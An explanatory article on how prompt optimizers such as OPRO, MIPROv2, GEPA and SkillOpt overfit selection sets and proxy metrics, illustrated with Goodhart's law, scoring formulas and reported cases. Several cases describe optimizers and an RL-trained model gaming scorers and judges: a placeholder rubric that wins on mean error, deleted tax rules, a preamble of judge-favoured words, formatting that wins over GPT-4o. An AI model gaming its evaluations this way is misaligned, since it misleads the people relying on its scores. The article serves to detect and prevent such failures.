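# Overfitting of optimized prompts to development sets and proxy metrics

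## How prompt optimizers work and why their scores can mislead

A prompt is the text that tells a language model what to do with an input. A prompt optimizer proposes new prompts, scores them on examples and keeps those that score best. People use one when they cannot retrain the model or when tuning the wording by hand takes too long. Wording matters more than one would guess, and its effects are hard to predict. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested similar instructions on a benchmark of school maths problems with Google's PaLM 2-L model. "Let's think step by step." gave 71.8% correct answers, "Let's solve the problem together." gave 60.5%, and a sentence combining the two gave 49.4%.

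An automatic search can find good wordings that no person would think to try, but its final score alone can't show whether a prompt does the job better. The score can also rise because the prompt happened to suit the examples used in the search, or because it satisfies the scoring rule without doing the job.

### One round of search

Suppose a shop wants a language model to sort customer messages into four queues: billing, delivery, returns and technical faults. Staff have labelled 300 old messages with the right queue. The optimizer starts from a seed prompt, perhaps "Sort this message into one of four queues", which is also the baseline for measuring any gain.

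The optimizer runs the seed prompt on a handful of messages and scores one point for each output that matches the staff label. This score is the proxy metric, a computable stand-in for what the shop wants. In one of the failures, a customer complains of a double charge for a parcel that never came. The model chose delivery, but the staff label is billing. The optimizer then passes the prompt, the failed messages and the correct labels to a second language model to write a better prompt. The second model adds a rule to choose billing when a customer asks for money back.

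The optimizer scores this revised prompt, called a candidate, and keeps it if it scores better than earlier prompts. The next round starts from one of the prompts it has kept. When the optimizer reaches its limit on model calls, it returns the candidate with the best score.

The tutorial *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* optimizes a prompt for writing haiku, using DSPy, a software library for building programs out of language-model calls. The metric is a piece of code that checks the number of lines, the syllable counts, the share of adjectives and articles, the tense and a few other things. The seed prompt is one sentence long. A run on the "light" setting, which tries around six candidates, turned it into a long list of rules and raised the score from 78.1% to 90.1%. Many of the new rules match the metric's checks almost one for one: exact 5-7-5 syllables, sparse adjectives, minimal articles,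 no first person. The higher score therefore doesn't show whether anybody would prefer the new haiku.

### Four optimizers

OPRO, the method of Yang, Wang and colleagues, uses a model to write candidate instructions. It shows the model the 20 best instructions so far, ordered from worst to best with their scores, along with three sample problems, and asks for a new instruction with a higher score. It does not explain individual failures to the model. Each step repeats this request eight times and adds the new instructions and their scores to the history. In the maths experiments, every score came from the same 3.5% of the training problems, about 260 of them. By default, OPRO does not set aside separate examples for choosing the final instruction, and Yang and colleagues report that accuracy on the examples used in the search was often 5% to 20% higher than on the test examples.

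MIPROv2 searches jointly over a prompt's instruction and the worked examples that follow it. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024) introduced the original MIPRO, which first collects worked examples by running the program on training inputs. A language model then proposes several instructions, and MIPRO uses Bayesian optimization to look for the best combination. In this last step, a statistical model estimates from the scores so far which instructions and examples tend to do well, and the optimizer uses those estimates to choose what to try next. DSPy, which distributes MIPROv2, describes the same steps and also offers a mode that tunes only the instructions. A blog post, *What the Heck Even is the MIPROv2 Optimizer?* (2025), adds that the optimizer scores combinations on small batches of validation examples, so many of the scores that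 guide the search use only part of the validation data.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the optimizer closest to the shop's loop above. GEPA keeps a pool of candidate prompts. In each round, it runs one of them on a small batch of examples and gives a language model the full record of those runs: the reasoning, the tool calls, the score and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. The model then writes a revised prompt. If the revision scores higher than its parent on the small batch, GEPA scores it on a second, larger set of examples and adds it to the pool. GEPA chooses the next parent by comparing the candidates' scores on each example in the second set. A candidate with the top score on at least one example can remain eligible even if its average is mediocre, unless another candidate dominates it. Candidates that lead on many examples are more likely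 to be chosen. At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score.

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tunes a longer kind of prompt called a skill, a text file of procedures and rules that goes into an agent's context before each task. An agent is a language model together with its harness, which is the prompts, tools and control code around it. A separate model reads batches of the agent's runs and proposes edits, each of which adds, deletes or replaces a passage. By default, SkillOpt applies at most four edits at a time, and this limit falls as the search proceeds. A gate then scores the edited file on examples that the editing model has not read, and accepts the change only if the score is strictly higher than before. SkillOpt shows the editing model a list of the failed edits and the score drops they caused so that it does not repeat them. The finished files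 are 300 to 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and come from only one to four accepted edits.

### Feedback, selection and test examples

All of these programs use examples in up to three ways. The optimizer may read the inputs, outputs and errors of examples in the feedback set when it writes new candidates. Scores on the selection set decide which candidate survives. The feedback and selection sets together make up the development set. The test set is used only to measure the final gain. The shop might put 100 of its 300 messages in each of the feedback, selection and test sets.

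Many papers call the feedback set the "training set" and the selection set the "validation set". The term "held-out" is more confusing. The SkillOpt paper applies it to the selection set because the editing model never reads those examples. But scores on those examples determine which edits are kept, so selection tends to favor a file that happens to suit them. Only the test set is held out from both editing and selection, as an unbiased measurement requires. By default, OPRO uses one set of examples for both feedback and selection, so the test set is the only independent check.

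A little arithmetic shows why the development score needs such a check. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) defines the margin δₜ of a kept edit as its score on the selection set minus its parent's score on the same set. The gain that an optimizer reports is then the sum of the margins on the way from the seed to the returned skill:

reported gain = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ

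A strict gate like SkillOpt's discards every edit whose margin is not above zero, so the reported gain, which sums the remaining margins, cannot be negative. Even if every edit were useless, some would still pass by chance and make the total positive. The paper therefore tests whether a finished skill's gain on the test set exceeds the ordinary spread between repeated test runs of the seed, and whether its reported gain exceeds what selection alone would produce.

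In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran SkillOpt with the model Qwen3.8-27B on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need facts from more than one document. SkillOpt accepted one edit out of 20. That edit raised the selection score from 0.620 to 0.776 on F1, a measure of word overlap between the given answer and the correct one, but the score on 500 test questions fell by 3.2 points. In the same study, GEPA raised the same model's accuracy from 82.8% to 90.4% on 250 test problems from the maths benchmark MATH-500. Two results from one model cannot show how often either outcome occurs, but the first shows that a large gain on the selection set can accompany a loss on test questions.

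### Three parts of the gap

A test set catches only some of what can go wrong. The shop does not care about the metric as such. It wants each message to reach someone who can deal with it, next month as well as last month. Four quantities separate the reported score from that aim:

- S, the winning prompt's score on the selection set
- M, its score under the same metric on an unlimited supply of similar examples
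- G, its score on those same examples when people judge the outputs by the real goal
- L, its score when people judge its outputs on live traffic

The gap between the report and the real use is then a sum:

S − L = (S − M) + (M − G) + (G − L)

S − M is sampling error from scoring on a finite selection set. M − G is disagreement between the proxy metric and the goal. G − L is the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the examples used in development and the inputs that arrive later. By definition, the three terms add up to S − L, and any of them can be negative. For example, a metric that marks correct answers wrong for a missing full stop makes M lower than G.

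The figures below are invented, and they include the seed prompt because the shop has to choose between the two.

| Measurement | Winning prompt | Seed prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric on the selection set (S) | 84% | 72% | 12 points |
| Same metric, unlimited similar examples (M) | 78% | 72% | 6 points |
| People judge the outputs (G) | 70% | 68% | 2 points |
| People judge live traffic (L) | 66% | 65% | 1 point |

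For the winning prompt, the gap is 84 − 66 = 18 points, of which 6 come from sampling error, 8 from disagreement between the metric and the goal, and 4 from distribution shift. On a good test set with the same metric, the prompt would score about 78%, which would reveal the sampling error but not the other 12 points.

The last column matters more for the decision. An owner who reads only the selection scores expects a gain of 12 points but gets one point. Live traffic in this example is harder for both prompts, which explains part of the winner's shortfall but cancels out when the winner is compared with the seed. The rest of the shortfall affects only the winner, so it reduces the gain.

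If the shop had picked one prompt in advance and scored it once, the sampling error could have gone either way and would average out to zero over many repetitions. But an optimizer picks the highest of many scores, which tends to belong to a prompt that was lucky as well as good. This effect, called the winner's curse, grows with more candidates and shrinks with more selection examples. No number of extra examples will fix the other two parts. If staff labelled the old messages carelessly, using ten thousand of them would only measure more precisely how well a prompt matches the careless labels.

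### Goodhart's law

The second part of the gap is an example of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes a popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The paper also counts overfitting, the tendency of a system to fit its development examples better than new ones, as an instance of the law.

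Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures the law describes into four kinds by cause. These kinds call for different remedies in prompt search.

The regressional kind needs only an imperfect metric. Manheim and Garrabrant write it as

M = G + noise

Selecting the candidate with the highest measured score M favors both high true quality G and high noise, so the winner's G is predictably lower than its M. If true quality and noise both follow bell curves of equal width across the candidates, then on average only half of the winner's lead over the typical candidate is real. Sampling error on the selection set is one such source of noise, where M is the score on that set and G is the score on unlimited examples. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

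It is also mild. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest kind to deal with, since Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. In the bell-curve case, the top-scoring prompt is still the best bet and only the estimate of its quality is too high, so "collapse" is too strong a word. The owner can keep the prompt and retest it on fresh examples.

However, this reassurance depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law* analyses the same equation and finds only a weak effect when the noise is normal. But when the noise has a much heavier tail than the goal, so that extreme errors are much more likely than equally extreme values of G, a higher M goes with a lower G among the top scorers. This result does not apply exactly to accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%, but something similar happens whenever a metric has a loophole worth more points than any real improvement, because a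 long enough search will fill the top places with prompts that use the loophole.

Extremal failures arise when selection reaches a region where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds. Suppose the shop's code gives a point whenever the correct queue name appears anywhere in the output. Under the seed prompt, the model names one queue per message, and the code's scores match a human grader's every time. Then a candidate prompt includes the instruction "mention every queue that could be relevant". The model now lists all four, the score goes to 100%, and the output is useless. Checking the metric on the seed's outputs would not have revealed the problem. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes so sharply.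 Measuring again on fresh examples does not help here, because the candidate would score 100% on those too.

Causal failures come from acting on something that only accompanies quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models trained to predict how good an answer is, gives length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but making answers longer without making them more informative doesn't improve them. The same failure could occur in prompt optimization when a judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs, gives long replies higher grades. Adding "at least three paragraphs" to a prompt would then raise the grade without improving the answers. The most direct causal failure Manheim and Garrabrant describe is metric manipulation, where someone sets the measure directly, like a teacher who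 changes the grades. Copying the answers to the scored examples into the prompt is close to this.

The fourth kind, adversarial, requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In prompt search, the clearest case occurs after release, when customers who discover that the word "lawyer" gets them a faster reply start to use it and so cause part of the shift from G to L.

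It is less clear whether the model that writes the candidate prompts can count as an adversary. Its instruction to raise the score resembles the bounty, but it need not have any purpose of its own. Most loopholes can be found without deliberate strategy, because the optimizer tries many wordings and keeps whichever score well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out adversarial effects because the models of 2022 were too weak to produce them, but cautioned that more capable models might not be. That reason is weaker now that the DSPy tutorial uses GPT-5.4 to write its prompts.

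The kinds overlap. The candidate that lists all four queues is extremal because it produces unfamiliar kinds of output, and causal because it raises the metric without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant also say that the kinds often occur together. For a prompt's owner, it is more useful to distinguish ordinary noise from loopholes. Noise makes the winning prompt look better than it is, and testing it on fresh examples shows by how much. A loophole can make the wrong prompt win, which can be detected only by judging the outputs in a different way.

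### A small-scale case

According to Manheim and Garrabrant, the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much the proxy is optimized. Prompt search is modest by that standard. It leaves the model's trained weights unchanged, so deleting the new text restores the old behaviour. The search is also short. In experiments with Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues gave GEPA between 1,839 and 7,051 scored runs per task, compared with 24,000 for a reinforcement-learning method that changes weights. The optimized prompt is about a page of ordinary language, which a person can compare with the seed prompt line by line.

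Short searches still have large effects. Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to search for prompts that made a model fail. The prompts still had to contain everything the task required and could not contradict it. The search inserted trivia: honey never spoils, the Nile is the longest river, dolphins sleep with one eye open. With that text in the prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition maths problems fell from 76% to 10%. The prompt looks silly but harmless, and its wording does not explain the drop. The researchers found the cause in the outputs, most of which ended with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of an answer.

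## Choosing a metric that code can compute

The shop's metric gives one point when the output matches the staff label, which is enough when only four answers are possible. For free text, someone has to decide how closely an output must match the reference answer, and an optimizer can raise the score in any way that rule allows. The four common kinds of metric suit a search that needs thousands of scores, because code computes them almost instantly and always gives the same output the same score.

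Exact match is 1 if the output is the same as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Scoring programs usually normalize both texts first. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) is typical in that it converts text to lower case, removes punctuation and articles, collapses spaces, and accepts any listed alias of the answer.

Token-level F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision P is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the output, and

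F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a question has several reference answers, an answer's score is usually defined as its highest F1 against any of them, as in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022).

Jaccard overlap divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in either of them:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity (J) suits longer passages and is often used with a pass mark. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) released over 13,000 expert annotations marking the parts of contracts a person should review. The dataset's public scoring program counts a passage as found when J is at least 0.50, and *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) follows the same rule.

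Here are the three scores for a question whose reference answer is "Paris", after the usual tidying:

| Output | Exact match | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paris, France | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Paris, Texas | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Lyon | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the reference answer is "Paris", the response "Paris, France" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Instructing the model to reply with only the name raises F1 to 1 and exact match from 0 to 1, although the longer answer was already right. "Paris, Texas" gets the same scores as "Paris, France". *PEDANTS* (2024) compared automatic scores with human judgments and found that exact match and F1 were wrong most often on answers that paraphrased the reference or gave more detail than it did.

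A weighted composite adds several scores together. Giummarra and colleagues used

s = 0.45q + 0.20f + 0.20c + 0.15r

where q is quality (F1 on HotpotQA, exact match on MATH-500), f measures format, c is exact match, and r is 1 if the call to the model succeeded. On MATH-500, q and c are both exact match, so correctness carries 0.65 of the weight. A wrong answer in the right format still earns 0.35, while a reply with no readable answer earns 0.15. A prompt that makes the model guess instead of leaving the answer out therefore gains 0.20 per problem even if every guess is wrong. The researchers treat exact match and F1 as their main results and the composite as a supplement.

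### When a better format is a real gain

Whether "Paris" is a better answer than "Paris, France" depends on how the answer is used. If a program looks it up in a list of cities, the longer answer matches no entry, so the brevity rule fixes a real fault. If a person reads it, the rule changes little and may remove a useful detail.

*When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) studies small language models whose answers may be correct but come in a form that software cannot use. Prompt optimization raised the share of outputs that were both correct and usable from 0% to 34.27%. This gain matters to someone whose software reads the output, even if it came only from better formatting and the models got no better at the task itself.

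A higher score can also reflect almost no real improvement. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, with three different answering prompts. F1 was 18.7% with the first, 36.1% with the second and 52.9% with the third, which asked for terse answers. The paper attributes the whole difference to verbosity. An optimizer that started from the wordiest prompt could have reported a gain of 34 points even though the model found no more facts. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) scored the same set of LoCoMo answers with F1 and with a judge model told to ignore wording, and the two scores differed by 27.5 points.

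Optimizers readily produce prompts that ask for short answers. The optimized HotpotQA prompts in *FAPO* (2026) and *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) both forbid full sentences. The FAPO prompt also requires an answer every time, and the prompt that GEPA wrote for one of Giummarra and colleagues' models describes never returning an empty response as the most important rule. Exact match and F1 don't deduct anything for a wrong answer, so under either metric a guess can only help. Guessing may be harmless for a shop, but where a wrong answer is worse than no answer, the metric has to penalize errors or give credit for abstaining.

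One way to separate format from content is to remove differences in style before scoring. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) simplifies every system's answers in the same way and then computes F1. If a prompt's gain disappears after simplification, it was mostly in format. The simplifier can also make mistakes, so somebody should read a few of its outputs.

### What GEPA improved on MATH-500

Giummarra and colleagues divide what a prompt can improve into three layers, which an overall accuracy figure mixes together. The content layer covers the reasoning and facts. Answer realization covers whether the model turns that content into a complete, readable answer in the form the scorer accepts. Completion covers whether the call returns a reply instead of failing or timing out.

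Their experiment with DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, shows how much the distinction matters. GEPA's prompt raised exact match on 250 test problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The researchers checked every problem whose result had changed and found that 18 had gone from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. In 12 of the 18, the model with the seed prompt had used up its 4,096 output tokens without giving a visible answer. In the other six, its answer was mathematically equivalent to the reference but in a different notation, such as 106 for 106° or E for (E). GEPA's prompt contains a rule for that last case. The researchers found no problem on which the new prompt had corrected a visible mathematical mistake.

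The net gain of 5.6 points consists of 4.8 from the 12 missing answers and 2.4 from the six differences in notation, minus 1.6 for the four losses. A more tolerant scorer would have removed the 2.4 points, because brackets around the letter of the correct option don't matter to anyone asking for it. The 4.8 points benefit anyone who needs an answer within the token limit. But the empty replies contain no reasoning to inspect, so it is unknown how many of those problems the model had already solved.

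With Qwen3.8-27B, one call timed out under the seed prompt and one under GEPA's, so timeouts cannot explain GEPA's gain. The records support more correct outcomes but don't show whether the hidden reasoning improved. With the same model, nine of SkillOpt's 250 calls timed out and scored zero, so its accuracy was 86.4% over all problems and 89.6% over the calls that finished. The researchers tested the prompts one after another, so a slow server, rather than the skill file, may have caused these timeouts.

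Format rules can lower a score too. On HotpotQA, the only edit that SkillOpt accepted for DeepSeek added an instruction to include qualifiers in answers, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". Test F1 fell by 6.2 points, and the selection gain that led SkillOpt to accept the edit was well within noise. Some of the longer answers would have satisfied a human reader just as well as the short ones.

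### Scorers that forgive too much

A scorer that accepts almost any format cannot detect when a reply breaks the format the prompt requires. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran the prompt optimizers GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad (which revises prompts using a model's written criticism) on HotpotQA with Claude Haiku 4.5. The seed prompt included an instruction to reply with a single JSON object (JSON is a text format that programs can read) and nothing else, but the scorer took the first JSON object anywhere in the reply.

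| Prompt | Exact match, 200-token limit | Replies with no JSON object | Exact match, 1,024-token limit | Replies that open with reasoning, 1,024-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 19.3% | 0.7% | 19.3% | 2.7% |
| GEPA | 53.6% | 27.5% | 62.2% | 38.9% |
| MIPROv2 | 40.6% | 47.0% | 63.9% | 62.2% |
| TextGrad | 51.7% | 13.9% | 54.9% | 25.7% |

All three optimizers at least doubled exact match. But the new prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before answering, and the 200-token limit cut off many replies before the answer appeared. Raising the limit fixed this, but the replies still began with reasoning, which would break any program that expects pure JSON. With the seed prompt, the model also broke the format rule in over 90% of replies, mostly by wrapping the JSON object in code fences, which are easy to strip.

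Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and scoring rules in advance. Under those rules, the optimizers also caused 1,110 new citation violations, but 98.4% of these were replies with no readable object and therefore no citation to check. Han and Kim made this breakdown and the comparison of token limits after seeing the first results, and they tested only one task model. They recommend reporting the share of unreadable and truncated replies alongside accuracy.

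### Failures in a production system

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what can happen when an optimizer runs for months against an evaluation with defects like these. The field report covers ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases each, nine on legal and commercial documents and one on code quality. It lists eleven ways the evaluation went wrong, including four biases of the judge model and several problems in the code and data around it.

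The report has one author, who describes internal systems that outsiders cannot inspect. The figures come from single runs with one family of models, and nobody has replicated them. In the code suite, engineers scored only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the rest. Wahi also warns that the list does not show how common each failure is. The report is still useful as evidence that these failures can happen, and the mechanisms are simple enough to check elsewhere.

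In an early prototype, an optimizer rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and it kept the version with the lowest mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's rating and the human one. One candidate replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose with none of the expected rating fields, so the parser failed and the surrounding code silently filled in a 3 for every rating. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the selection step promoted the prompt. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the problem, although a table later in the same report counts it among the rejections by automatic gates.

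Five invented ratings show how a constant guess can win.

| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D | Item E | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| Grader | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Constant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.2 |

The grader's errors are 3, 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the constant's are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. The grader gets two items exactly right and tends to rate better items higher, while the constant gets one right and rates every item the same. The constant still has the lower mean error, 1.2 against 1.4, because it is never off by more than 2. The best constant is always the median of the human ratings, and its error depends only on how widely those ratings spread. A grader with a larger mean error will score worse than this constant, however much useful information its ratings carry.

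Calculating the error separately for each rating level and then averaging does not help in this example, because on a balanced set, such as this one with one item per level, the result equals the ordinary error. *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (2019) uses this average for tweets because some levels are much more common than others. It is more useful here to require that a grader beat the best constant rating and to also report exact matches.

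In another of Wahi's cases, a candidate prompt asked for a list of findings instead of a single JSON object. The model returned a list and classified everything correctly, but the scoring script expected an object and crashed. Depending on how the surrounding code handled the crash, either the whole run stopped or the candidate received a 0% pass rate and the system discarded a good edit.

On the compliance suites, an agent passed the extraction test if the passage it quoted had a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.50 with the passage a reviewer had marked. Agents, like human reviewers, often quote only the operative sentence or replace boilerplate with an ellipsis. Suppose the reviewer marked 60 distinct words and the agent quotes only the 25 that matter. The answer is correct, but it fails because the overlap is 25/60, or 0.42. An agent that quotes 110 distinct words, including all 60, scores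 0.55 and passes. An optimizer can therefore be rewarded for adding "quote the whole clause" to the prompt, even if lawyers don't want the longer quote.

Wrong labels did more harm. The program that turned reviewers' feedback into labels marked a clause as compliant whenever a particular string was missing from the metadata, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. It gave the label "compliant" to one agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the scorer counted a false alarm. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt to remove the false alarm, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job. A held-out score based on the same faulty labels might well have risen too.

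### Tests to run before the search

An hour of work on the metric costs far less money than a search. In Wahi's run on the hundred-case suite, nearly all the money went into computing the score. Evaluation used about 45 million tokens, while the models that diagnosed failures, wrote edits and reviewed them used about 15,000.

The easiest way to test a metric is to write some outputs by hand, including deliberately bad, empty and reworded ones, and score them. For example, the message from the shop's customer who was charged twice belongs in billing. The table compares the loose metric, which accepts the queue name anywhere in the output, with one that requires the tidied output to equal the queue name.

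| Hand-written output | Score it deserves | Contains "billing" | Equals "billing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| This one is for billing. | depends on the shop's software | 1 | 0 |
| billing, delivery, returns, technical faults | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Delivery, not billing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Twenty such lines take perhaps an hour to write and need no model calls. *Learning What Not to Forget* (2026) validated a judge model in much the same way, on crafted correct, wrong and paraphrased answers. This method can miss failures because people only write the bad outputs they can imagine, and an optimizer may produce others.

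These outputs should go through the whole scoring program, because the fallback that filled in a 3 was in the error-handling code and a test of the formula alone would have missed it. An unreadable reply should get the worst possible score. On an error measure, where zero is perfect, that is the largest possible error, which is 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The owner should also compute the score of a constant answer, which takes one line of code. A fuller test runs a ruined prompt, such as an empty one or a placeholder, over the selection set. This takes as much compute as scoring one ordinary candidate and tests the model, the parser and the metric together. It won't catch loopholes that only a well-formed prompt can trigger.

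Parse failures should be counted separately from wrong answers, because the answer format can change how often they occur. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026), 13.97% of observations for a Llama model on one dataset included at least one invalid response when the model had to answer in codes, compared with 8.16% when it answered in words. The researchers also ran every saved response through a second, more tolerant parser to see whether their conclusions held. Both steps need only saved outputs and a few lines of code. It also helps to save the reason each reply ended. Han and Kim had not done this, and had to infer truncation because every unreadable reply was exactly 200 tokens long. A count of parse failures misses replies that parse but have the wrong value in the answer field after correct reasoning, a problem that *When Correct Isn't Usable* also observed.

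Wahi's system automatically rejects an edit if the edited prompt declares a different output format or no longer parses. This check takes almost no compute and would have stopped the edit that asked for a list, but it covers only the prompt, not the replies. In Han and Kim's experiments, the optimized prompt still contained the requirement's key phrase in 61 of 63 cases, including some where the replies routinely broke the format.

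If 5% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one bad label, but if only 1% are wrong, the chance is 39%. At two minutes per label, a person can check 50 in under two hours. It makes sense to start with the examples scored as failures for the seed prompt, since the optimizer will base its edits on those. With a seed accuracy of 72% on 200 development messages, the shop would have 56 to read. Wahi's inverted tax label, which a reviewer's comment contradicted, would have been among the failures, as would a label in the contract suite that required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. When the label and the model make the same mistake, the example is scored as a success, so some of the sample should come from the apparent successes.

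If the metric subtracts penalties, arithmetic shows whether a gain elsewhere can outweigh them. Suppose the shop's model also drafts replies, and the score is accuracy minus 0.2 times the share of replies that promise an unauthorized refund. An edit that adds five points of accuracy and puts such a promise in 20% of replies changes the score by 0.05 − 0.04 = +0.01, so the optimizer keeps it. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide to the company's AlphaEvolve optimizer, covers this problem and a related one, in which a search raises one part of a weighted sum and neglects the others. Its remedies are a much larger penalty, a smaller weight for the dominant part, and an explicit instruction that a violation makes a solution invalid regardless of score. The guide allows two or three trial runs for setting the weights, so this test takes more resources than the others when arithmetic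 isn't enough.

A stricter rule gives zero to any output that breaks a requirement, however accurate it is. When Han and Kim tried this on HotpotQA, the share of replies under GEPA that were strictly valid JSON rose from 19.2% to 73.7%, but exact match fell from 53.6% to 47.4%. MIPROv2 returned the seed prompt in all six of its question-answering runs. They did not establish why, but the seed scored only about 5% on HotpotQA under the strict rule and zero on the other dataset, so the search had little to start from. Scoring the seed once under the final metric before optimizing would reveal this problem, but not a requirement missing from the metric.

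## Using another model as the judge

Suppose the shop also wants its model to draft replies to customers. Many replies could satisfy the same customer, so matching a draft against one reference text would penalize good answers. People can't grade the thousands of drafts that a search produces. The usual substitute is a judge model that grades each draft against a rubric (a written list of what to look for).

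In pointwise judging, the judge grades one draft at a time, say from 1 to 5, and a prompt's score is its average grade. This suits an optimizer because every candidate gets a number on the same scale, but the judge has to apply that scale consistently. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two drafts for the same message, one from each of two prompts, and picks the better one. The judge doesn't need a consistent scale for this, but it may favour whichever draft comes first, and comparing 20 candidates with each other takes 190 comparisons per message.

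Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, built an optimizer that uses pairwise judging and shuffles the order of the two outputs. They also had each kind of judge pick the best of the same 50 prompts for answering search-engine questions. The prompt picked by pairwise judging scored higher on the test set in seven of eight combinations of model and task. A judge also produced the test scores, but it could see the reference answers.

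### Random errors and consistent ones

Some of a judge's mistakes are random. If it reverses the right verdict on a random fraction e of the drafts, a prompt with a true pass rate p gets an expected measured pass rate of

e + (1 − 2e)p

With e at 10%, true rates of 60% and 70% appear as 58% and 66%. The measured gain shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the better prompt still scores higher if there are enough examples.

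Extra examples don't remove a consistent preference, such as one for long replies, because the same prompts gain from it on message after message.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), by the same author as the field report, points out that a judge whose grades are all too high by the same amount still ranks every output correctly, so this error is harmless to a search. Leniency misleads the optimizer when it depends on something that a prompt can change. In the field report's code suite, the judge gave a service that never released its memory 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while the human expert gave it 1. The judge also gave 4 to a library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and called the error handling defensive. A prompt for writing code could gain points with this judge by asking for conventional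 names.

A judge can be too harsh in the same selective way. In a contract suite, an agent flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging a stray semicolon in the same clause. A human expert agreed with the agent.

It can be hard to tell from search results whether a judge's errors were random or consistent. On a benchmark task about geometric shapes, the Llama 3.3 judge that Wu and colleagues used picked the right answer only 59% of the time when two prompts gave different answers, where guessing would give 50%. The prompt their optimizer ranked first stayed around sixth to eighth in accuracy among 20 prompts, however many rounds they ran. With a judge that always chose the more accurate prompt, the same search found the best one by the fourth round. Purely random errors should have averaged out over many comparisons, so a consistent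 preference for some wrong answers is a plausible cause, although there may also have been too few comparisons. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the judge, it picked the right answer 87% of the time.

### A preamble of favoured words

The clearest case of a prompt search following a judge's bias comes from Wahi's field report, though outsiders can't check it or the report's other cases. In the compliance suites, a judge compared the agent's explanation of a violation with one written by a human reviewer. The judge weighted certain standard terms heavily. It once failed an agent that had flagged the right clause and correctly called it invalid, because the explanation lacked an expected phrase.

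The optimizer changed the task prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of vocabulary that the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent's precision in finding defects did not change, and Wahi concludes that the whole gain came from the wording.

Unchanged precision doesn't quite prove this, because an explanation can become clearer while the findings stay the same. A direct test would be to add the preamble to the old explanations and have the judge grade them again. The size of the jump is also uncertain, since the report gives percentages without counts. The compliance suites have fewer than 20 cases each. At that size, 23.1% can only be 3 of 13, and 80.0% is possible only with 5, 10 or 15 cases. The two figures therefore come from different numbers of cases, unless Wahi pooled several suites.

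### A formatting style that won over GPT-4o

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes a similar failure in reinforcement learning, where training changed the model's weights rather than its prompt. GPT-4o checked each answer to a HotpotQA question against the reference answer, and the model earned a reward if GPT-4o marked its answer correct. In one of 16 runs, with the small model Qwen3-4B, the score rose suddenly after about 400 steps. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training, the share of answers GPT-4o marked correct rose from about 5% to about 95%.

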